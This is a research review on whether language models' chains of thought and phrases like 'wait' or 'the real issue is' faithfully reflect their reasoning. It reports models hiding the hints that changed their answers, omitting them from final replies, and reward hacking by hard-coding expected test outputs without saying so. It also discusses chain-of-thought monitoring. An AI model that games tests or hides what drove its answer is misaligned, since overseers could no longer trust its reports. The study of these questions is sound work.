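Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Their easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a test that covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question has four options. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong. They used three methods:

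1. **A probe.** They trained a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far, learns which ones to weight most, and predicts the final answer.
2. **A forced answer.** They ended the reasoning early and made the model choose one of the four letters immediately. The probabilities it gives the letters show how strongly it favors each one.
3. **A monitor.** They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the first model was heading for. The monitor had instructions not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

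The probe and the forced answer draw on the model itself, while the monitor uses only what a human reader would see. A probe could in principle learn to compute answers that the model hasn't reached. Forcing an answer involves no training, so it is a useful check on the probe, and the two methods showed the same broad pattern.

The probe had to combine many tokens to predict the final answer well. On the easier questions, the best probe for R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all cutoff points. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time, little better than guessing. The favored answer therefore doesn't seem to be present in every token's activations.

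### Easy questions and hard questions

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, but the monitor couldn't predict the model's answer until later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the text reads like deliberation even though the model has already settled on an answer.

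To measure how performative the reasoning is, they plot each method's accuracy against the share of the reasoning it has seen, then average the difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the monitor's. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole chain of thought, while the monitor's rises from 40% to 92%. The gains are 0.10 and 0.52, so the average slopes differ by 0.42. In this case, the text was mostly revealing an answer that the model already favored. If both curves rose from 50% to 90%, the difference would be 0, because the text would be revealing the answer as fast as the model was forming it.

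| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's result on the harder questions suggests that it was using its reasoning to find the answer. GPT-OSS's figure fell by only about half, so difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning text a reliable guide to which answer a model favors.

The measure compares the slopes of the two curves and ignores the distance between them. A monitor that stayed 20 points behind the probe from start to finish would score 0, even though the text left something out the whole time. The monitor was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which lowers its early accuracy and makes the easier questions look more performative.

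Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models distilled from R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on the easier questions started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, had usually settled on an answer at the start. A large model could also settle on the database as the cause as soon as it reads a complaint about a slow page, then write several paragraphs that appear to weigh the alternatives.

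### Where the corrections appear

A model that only pretended to deliberate might write "wait" and "hmm" regardless of how sure it was. To test this, Boppana and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and had Gemini label those where the model changed course. They called a response highly confident if the probe gave its answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On the easier questions, 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this threshold.

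| Share of steps with a marker | R1, highly confident | R1, other responses | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration ("hmm", "but wait") | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Realization ("oh", "I see now") | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Backtracking ("actually", "no, that's wrong") | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 9.6% |

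Correction markers track uncertainty in these models. A step in one of R1's less confident responses was 2.25 times as likely to contain a marker as a step in a highly confident one. For GPT-OSS, the ratio was 1.8. Realizations are the closest match to "I see the problem", and GPT-OSS was six times as likely to write one in a less confident response. But realizations were so rare in both kinds of response that labeling a few steps differently could change that ratio a lot.

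The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes the stronger claim that these markers occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate, 3.8% of steps, helps explain the difference. It implies that the less confident responses contained about 85% of the markers but also about 72% of all steps, so about 72% of the markers would have appeared there even if R1 had placed them at random. A response also counted as less confident if the probe's confidence dropped below 90% just once, so it need not contain a large shift.

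Question difficulty may also explain part of the link. A hard question can make a model unsure and also lead it to make more mistakes that need correcting. A reader who already knows the question is hard would then learn less from "wait" than the ratios suggest.

### Whether they coincide at the same step

Marking the moment when the answer changes is a stronger test than tracking uncertainty across a whole response. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, then checked whether a marker appeared within ten steps.

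For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. The diagnosis view predicts this, since it holds that the model's answer changes first and the model then reports the change. But the pattern disappeared on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS on the easier questions, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of the stretches without one, while on the harder questions markers were less common after a shift. GPT-OSS's markers also seemed to come before its shifts, which would fit the shaping view. The researchers found that all these results changed substantially when they varied the number of steps or the size of the shift, and they concluded that there is no consistent relationship.

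In individual responses, words of correction can still coincide closely with a change in the probe's prediction. In one example, R1 had to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. "Wait, I see the problem" describes this kind of event, but the statistics don't show that such matches are typical.

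### Whether the corrections help

A model can change course without improving its answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether changes of course lead to right answers. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At regular points during training, they had each model attempt the 500 math problems in MATH-500. The smallest model also attempted 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which a player slides blocks around a grid to free a car. With eight attempts at each problem and several levels of randomness, they collected more than a million chains of thought.

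A passage counted as a *reasoning shift* only if it contained a cue such as "wait" and the model also revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. GPT-4o made the judgments and recorded no shift in unclear cases. It agreed with the majority of human labelers on 18 of 20 test examples, although pairs of humans agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

Across all three models, 6.31% of attempts contained a shift. They also tested GPT-4o and R1 for comparison.

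| Model and task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, math | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, math | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, math | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

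The Rush Hour puzzles distort the totals. About 83% of the smallest model's shifts occurred on these puzzles, which it almost never solved. Its overall accuracy was 2.6% on attempts with a shift and 16.4% on attempts without one, mostly because so many of the attempts with a shift were at Rush Hour. Without these puzzles, the rate of shifts across the three trained models would be about 2.8%.

The math results are more informative, but hard problems cause both shifts and mistakes. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap between attempts with and without shifts shrank from 18 percentage points to 8 for the smallest model, from 38 to 8 for the larger Qwen, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. On crosswords, the apparent advantage of shifts shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

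The remaining gaps don't prove that changing course did harm. A model is more likely to change course when an attempt is going badly, so those attempts would often have failed anyway. The math prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, which left little room to start again.

The paper also defines a stricter "aha" moment, with three conditions: earlier versions of the model almost always failed the problem, they rarely changed course on it, and the current version's attempts in which it changed course were right more often than its attempts overall. Only 1.79% of the smallest model's attempts qualified. If sudden insight is this rare, it can't explain much of the improvement from training.

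### Making a model reconsider

Prompting the smallest model to change course worked better than waiting for it to do so. After each first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the model again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones.

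That gain is an average over all the attempts, whether the model was sure or not. To separate them, the researchers used *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each token, and Σ means summing over all tokens. The entropy H is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two. The researchers averaged H over each first attempt. In a somewhat larger set of attempts, the fifth with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points from reconsidering, and the rest gained 5.8.

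The benefit may not extend far beyond this model. The larger Qwen gained 6 points on math, but Llama lost 4, and the smallest model gained less than half a point on crosswords. The link with uncertainty is also less certain than the 15.4 suggests. In a regression that adjusted for the problem and for whether the first attempt was right, entropy had no reliable effect on the second attempt's accuracy in math. However, a smaller test found a strong effect for each of three different wordings, such as "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", so the word "wait" is probably not essential to any benefit from reconsidering.

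### Uncertainty without insight

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues) presents correction markers as mostly genuine, and *The Illusion of Insight* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro) presents them as mostly useless. Both can be right, because the first compares the markers with whether the model was unsure and the second with whether it ended up with the right answer.

A hypothetical student takes a test with 100 problems. She is sure of 60 and gets 57 of them right without rechecking. She is unsure of the other 40, and writes "wait" and rechecks on half of them. She gets 10 of those 20 right, compared with 8 of the 20 she doesn't recheck. Her accuracy is 50% when she writes "wait" and 81% when she doesn't, even though rechecking earned her two extra points. Her "wait" reflects real doubt, and rechecking helps a little, but "wait" is a very poor sign that her answer is right.

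The studies also count different events. Boppana and colleagues count markers per step, so at R1's overall rate a response with 50 steps would contain about two markers. The other study counts whole attempts and requires a change of plan. R1 also has more than 80 times as many parameters as the largest of the three small models, and it may have learned better when to correct itself.

Both studies tested R1, but under very different conditions. Boppana and colleagues allowed it up to 30,000 tokens, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro matched its prompts to those of the small models, which were limited to 750 tokens on math. Their paper also gives two inconsistent rates of shifts for R1 on math, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables. For both reasons, their R1 results are weak evidence about how the model normally reasons.

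In math, the smallest model was less likely to change course when its entropy was higher, which seems to contradict the finding that markers accompany uncertainty. This may be because the two results measure uncertainty differently. Entropy covers every choice of word, so it can be high because the next sentence could be phrased in many ways, even when the model's answer is not in doubt. The probe measures only uncertainty among four options. The evidence that markers signal uncertainty about the answer therefore comes from R1 and GPT-OSS, and it may not apply to small models.

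### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

The same word can serve different purposes at different points in the reasoning. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off the chain of thought at various points and asked for an answer, to track the probability of the correct one. When a model solved a problem, this probability usually jumped at some point. The researchers call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. Rethinks often introduce a new idea, as in "Wait, but in this case", while recalls typically introduce a check of an answer the model has already found.

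One comparison used two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek trained one on about 800,000 examples, while the other, s1.1-32B, learned from only about 1,000 reasoning texts written by DeepSeek's R1. The model with less training wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks. But a rethink by the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The small set of examples seems to have taught s1.1 to say "wait" without teaching it when to do so.

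That comparison supports part of the habit view and part of the diagnosis view. A model can learn to say "wait" from examples without having much of the ability that makes the word informative, and more training can make the word a better signal. But the study is correlational, so it doesn't show that "wait" caused any of the jumps.

Overall, "wait" was a weak sign of a wrong answer in the DeepSeek model's text. Its average probability at the start of a new paragraph was 25.8% in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in reasoning that ended in a right one. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, at 1.6% before wrong answers and 4.1% before right ones.

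In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a model settles on an answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and located the sentence that raised its confidence the most, which they call the *commitment boundary*. In GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in *Reasoning Theater*, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The model usually reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the test. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached it after only 13% to 23%.

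The models kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, but this had little effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-OSS 20B competition math problems and changed some of the numbers in its reasoning by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they cut the text off at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first case the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer.

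The claim that late rechecking does nothing also follows partly from the study's definitions. If a late "wait" had overturned the answer, the study would have classed the earlier answer as a temporary guess and probably placed the boundary later. Scalena and colleagues did find such temporary guesses, which the models held with some confidence and then revised. They also kept only cases where reasoning had improved the result, which excluded responses where the model knew the answer from the start, like many of R1's on the easier questions.

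A late recheck may still be genuine. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it. To test whether the model is really checking, researchers could plant an error before the boundary and see whether the model catches it in later steps.

### The model's state just before "wait"

If "wait" is more than a habit, something in the activations before it should reflect the state of the reasoning. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for this in a model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from R1. They broke its activations down into 32,768 *features*, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts or situations. For each one, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they switched the feature off:

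contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature off)

Many of the 50 features that raised the probability most were active on words such as "wait" and "but" where the model was backtracking. Some of the 50 that lowered it most were active when the model was finishing its reasoning or going back to the start.

They then *steered* the model, adding a feature to its activations as it wrote. Their example problem was to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. Some features that promote "wait" only made the model keep repeating the word, as a verbal habit would. Other features changed how it reasoned. Strengthening one of these made the model conclude that its solution was the only one. When the same feature was reversed, the model wrote "wait a second, hold on" and looked for another solution.

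These results suggest that whether the model writes "wait" partly depends on whether it is ready to stop. They don't show that it has found an error when it writes the word, because a model can keep going without finding one. All four features the researchers tested on 100 math problems made the responses longer, but accuracy stayed near the usual 81% for three and fell to 61% for the fourth. The detailed steering examples all come from one problem and one small model.

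### From "wait" to "the real issue is"

Most of this evidence concerns words that a model writes while it is still reasoning. "The real issue is" often appears in the finished reply, when the model has usually settled on an answer, so there is no reason to expect its internal answer to change when it writes the phrase. An unchanged answer would be evidence that "wait, that's wrong" did not mark a real correction, but a model must already have a steady answer to write "the real issue is" honestly.

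Correction markers are informative if they appear more often when the model is unsure, while diagnostic phrases are informative if they appear more often when it is sure. The ratio of 2.25 for R1's markers measures a link with uncertainty, so it can't be applied to diagnostic phrases.

"Therefore" may be a better guide to how a diagnostic phrase behaves, since it also introduces a conclusion. In the DeepSeek model that Hwang and colleagues tested, it was about 2.6 times as probable in reasoning that ended correctly, so conclusive wording can carry some information. But that result comes from chains of thought about problems with a single checkable answer. A finished reply also has to please readers, and preference tuning may reward decisive wording there regardless of the model's confidence.

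Researchers could adapt these methods to replies about the slow web page. As in the test proposed for the shaping view, they could stop each reply just before it names the cause and have the model finish it many times. Here, though, they would add the same neutral words, "the cause is", to every reply, whether it was about to say "the real issue is" or use plainer wording. If "the real issue is" tracks confidence, the model should name the same cause more consistently in replies that were about to use that phrase. A diagnosis can take many forms, unlike an answer to a question with four options, so someone would have to decide whether "too many queries" and "a slow database" count as the same cause.

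The results apply more directly to a coding agent that writes "wait, I see the problem" while it is still working. "Wait" suggests that the agent was unsure, and the studies of R1 and GPT-OSS give some support for that reading. The agent also claims to have found the cause, but the low accuracy after changes of course in math is a reason to look for a test result before believing that claim.

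## Whether stated reasons name what produced the answer

A model that blames the database for a slow page will often give a reason, such as "because the log shows 400 queries". The user can check the log for the 400 queries, but she can't check whether they led the model to its conclusion, as the sentence implies. The model may have blamed the database because she had mentioned that a colleague suspected it. In that case the stated reason would be unfaithful, even if the diagnosis is right and the log does show 400 queries.

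Asking the model how it reached its answer would only produce another stated reason. Researchers therefore introduce a reason for a particular answer themselves and check whether the model's explanation includes it.

### The hint experiment

The standard version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favors a wrong option, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
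3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought acknowledge the hint. Their share is the *faithfulness rate*.

If a model answers C without a hint attributed to a professor and B with it, the hint probably made the difference. A chain of thought that gives scientific reasons for B and never mentions the professor omits this probable cause of the answer.

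*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The prompts suggested an answer or arranged the options in a pattern that hinted at one, and models followed these cues without mentioning them. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues, this result rules out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

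Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

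*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest version so far. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with six types of hint. Five of the six were sentences or tags added to the question, and they changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought presented its answer as depending on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

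| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it in a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
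| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor shows how much the results depend on the definition. By the second method, nearly every chain of thought acknowledged the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as treating his opinion as a reason for the answer. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me check", then argue for B on other grounds, which mentions the influence without identifying it as one. A diagnostic phrase such as "the real reason is" makes a stronger claim than a mention, because it identifies something as a reason for the answer.

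Rates also ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a more generous judge could all have contributed.

In some of the cases counted as omissions, the hint may not have caused the change in answer. Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and a few of those changes will land on the hinted option by chance. The sixth type of hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to position A, gives a rough estimate of how many. It produced 186 matching changes. If the claim about the model's earlier answer also produced 186 by chance, those would make up 29% of its 650 cases, and the faithfulness rate for the rest would be about 50% instead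 of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79% to 84%.

The models disclosed much less in their finished replies, where diagnostic phrases often appear. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Brevity could also explain much of it, since the prompt told the models to select one option and a one-letter reply has no room for reasons. Either way, a user who reads only the reply misses most of the evidence about what influenced it.

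### What an omission proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a model's explanation unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint. That standard assumes that a model's internal computation can be described completely as a series of steps. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe the others accurately. For example, a juror may correctly say that fingerprint evidence led to her verdict without mentioning that she also found a witness likable.

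This defense works better for modest explanations than for emphatic ones, which an omission can make false. For example, a colleague's suggestion and the log might both have led the model to name the database as the cause. "One reason is the log" would then be true even if the model didn't mention the suggestion, but "the real reason is the log" would be false if the model would have named the server without the suggestion.

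Hints are also an unusual kind of reason. Copying an option from a hint takes no work, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Levy and colleagues' whiteboard comparison suggests that other problems are different, because the model has to write down any intermediate result it will need later. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues support this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Du, Hoyle and colleagues summarize the finding in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) as a tendency for reasoning to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

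METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and its experiments suggest that the text might hold enough information for developers to monitor a model. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, but a reasonable one for monitoring, because the text can reveal what a model plans to do even if it doesn't explain why.

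In the slow page example, this argument gives more reason to trust some sentences than others. An agent that has to compare a dozen timings will probably write them down and use what it wrote. The phrase "the real issue is" doesn't record a timing, so the agent's need for working memory doesn't make the phrase more likely to be accurate.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in responses to ordinary prompts. One method was to reverse a comparison, such as asking whether B is greater than A instead of whether A is less than B, and look for reasoning that supported incompatible answers. The paper also reports steps that a model itself called illogical when asked about them in a separate run. Such cases were a fairly low percentage of responses, so the high rates of omission in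 hint experiments shouldn't be read as the share of everyday explanations that are false.

Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on whether the influence looks helpful or harmful. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If coding agents behave the same way, they might present a user's correct guess as their own discovery.

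### Adding 36 and 59

A model can also misdescribe its method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

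The explanation is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Human text contains many explanations of carrying, so a model can learn to explain the method without using it. The model also had no direct record of its steps, since its written answer contained only the sum.

Other models also use unfamiliar methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposes that they add by combining rotations, much like adding hours on a clock face. The researchers tested this by changing the internal representations and observing the effect on the answers, without asking the models to explain how they added.

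Both studies examined sums that the models did without writing out steps. If a model does the carrying in its chain of thought, the written digits may well produce the answer. In debugging, there is a similar risk when an agent names a fault immediately and then says it "traced the value through the program". It may instead have recognized a common mistake at sight. The fault could be real, but the user would have less reason to believe that the agent had ruled out other causes.

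### Whether the answer depends on the text

Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning by altering that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. They found that reliance on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

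Their rewording test is the most relevant to stock phrases. If the exact words carried hidden information, rewording them should have disrupted the model's reasoning. The researchers found little sign of this and concluded that hidden information in the wording was not an important source of the models' accuracy. Replacing "the real issue is" with a plainer phrase of the same meaning might therefore change little, although they didn't test that phrase and their models are now old.

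How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on how it organizes the work. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023), models split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. When the researchers corrupted this reasoning, the models changed their final answers much more often than when an ordinary chain of thought was corrupted.

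In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked models to answer 100 grade-school math problems with and without written reasoning, and counted the reasoning as faithful if the two answers differed. By that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27%. But two sound methods can produce the same answer, and a different answer may only mean that the model made a mistake when it had to answer immediately.

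Something is also wrong with the figures. The test grades each chain of thought separately, so collecting more of them shouldn't change the average much. Yet Opus 4.5's average rose from 27% with one chain of thought per problem to 89% with five. A fault in how the software read the answers seems more likely than a change in how the model reasons.

### Judged and actual importance

"The real issue is" tells the reader which part of an explanation matters most. Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a chain of thought shows which steps matter. They measured the importance of a step by its *advantage*:

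advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

To estimate each probability, they had the model continue 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. If 26 of the 50 continuations from before a step reach that answer and 47 of the 50 from after it do, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

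While solving a geometry problem, a model wondered whether its error was in the coordinates of point A. It was there, and finding the wrong sign largely settled the answer. Earlier in the same solution, the model had said that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but that step had no effect. Both sentences sound like a person catching a mistake. The first named a specific place to look, which might be a clue to why it mattered, but one pair can't show whether specific suspicions usually matter more.

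Du and colleagues collected 1,800 responses to competition and school math problems from each of three small Qwen3 models, with extended reasoning mode switched off. They called a step *consequential* if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential. Among that model's correct responses, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. Such steps therefore deserve attention as a group, even though most of them are not consequential.

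The researchers then asked other models to find the consequential steps by reading the text. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Critics trained on thousands of measured steps did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that these critics rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses and only 8% to 16% in right ones. Wrong responses may have been easier to judge because the consequential step was often the announcement of the final answer.

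In correct responses, about 2% of all steps were consequential. The critics were roughly 4 to 9 times as likely to flag a consequential step as an inconsequential one, yet at least 84% of the steps they flagged were inconsequential. If a model's own phrases marked important steps equally well, a reader who took every such phrase as the sign of a turning point would usually be mistaken.

All the judges in this experiment were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do. The judges also saw the text without data on how often the model would have reached the same answer anyway. The model that wrote the text might have better information about that frequency, but nobody has tested whether its diagnostic phrases reflect that information.

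A step's advantage doesn't measure its logical importance. If a model would find the answer from any point, every step has an advantage near zero, including the ones the argument needs. So if a model has already settled on the database as the cause, the sentence that names the database will have an advantage near zero, even if it reports the diagnosis accurately.

Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a cue. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time with extended reasoning, 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the narrator wasn't. The cue raised the share of cases in which the model sided with the narrator from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. Even sentences that mentioned the cue usually had no effect, because the cue had already decided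 the answer, so a model can honestly acknowledge an influence without that acknowledgment being part of its reasoning.

### Explanations that predict behavior

If a stated reason is real, it should help someone predict what the model will do when that reason is absent. A model that blames the database because of the log should be less likely to blame it when the log is missing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this with the *simulatability gain*:

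gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, with or without the explanation, then predicts the first model's answers to similar questions. If it were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain would be 6 points. Subtracting the 70% matters because many answers are easy to guess without the explanation. The study found that explanations improve the predictions.

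*Would this change your answer?* applied the same idea to unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations of two Qwen models did not improve predictions, whichever of five models made them. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain why these results differ from those of the positive study, which used classification decisions based on tables of data. A table lists everything the model could have relied on, so there are only a few possible reasons for an explanation to name. A complaint about a slow page is closer to the open-ended prompts, where the evidence for stated reasons is weaker.

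### Training models to give their real reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model to write reasoning that would help a second model predict its answers. They asked the first model a question that contained a cue, such as the user's own opinion. The second model read the chain of thought and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say that the cue had influenced it, for up to ten attempts. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

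On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of the cases where a cue changed GPT-OSS 120B's answer before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. An alarm was therefore at least 29 times as likely when a cue had changed the answer as when it had not.

The training made the model more open about its reasons but did not improve them. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband said he was saving it, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

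The improvement was much smaller for other kinds of reasons. When Hase and Potts used ordinary variations on a question instead of cues, predictions improved by at most about 2 points, and sometimes only because the model's answers had become more predictable. Training on cues didn't carry over to these variations. It also did little for cues against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. On a combined score for detection and false alarms, Qwen3-235B went from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This is a serious limit for diagnosis, which often works by ruling causes out. For example, a user who writes "I've already checked the images" is giving the model a cue against one possible cause.

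Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that needs no planted hint. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, information should flow from P to C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. This leads to three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: C leaves little doubt about A, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness*: once you know C, P tells you almost nothing more about A, so the shared information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
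- *Necessity*: changing C changes A.

An unmentioned hint violates completeness, because someone who has read the whole chain of thought could still predict the answer better by looking at the hint. The researchers approximated these quantities in several ways, such as blocking the model's access to the prompt or measuring how sensitive the answer is to each token. They tested the measures on two models, which acknowledged 89.4% and 54.3% of influential hints according to four AI judges. The measures of uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models correctly, but a measure of necessity based on blocking access reversed the order. Two models are a weak test, since a random ranking would be correct half the time.

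Jia and colleagues also changed how training updates a model's weights, to discourage the shortcut. In one experiment, they gave Gemma 3 models faulty code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models learned to pass nearly all of these, often by writing a table of the expected outputs, but passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Under standard training, the 4-billion-parameter model almost never mentioned the table in its reasoning. They designed the experiment to catch reasoning that describes a genuine analysis of the bug while the code only contains the answers. A sentence such as "the real issue is the loop condition" would then describe a repair that the model hadn't made.

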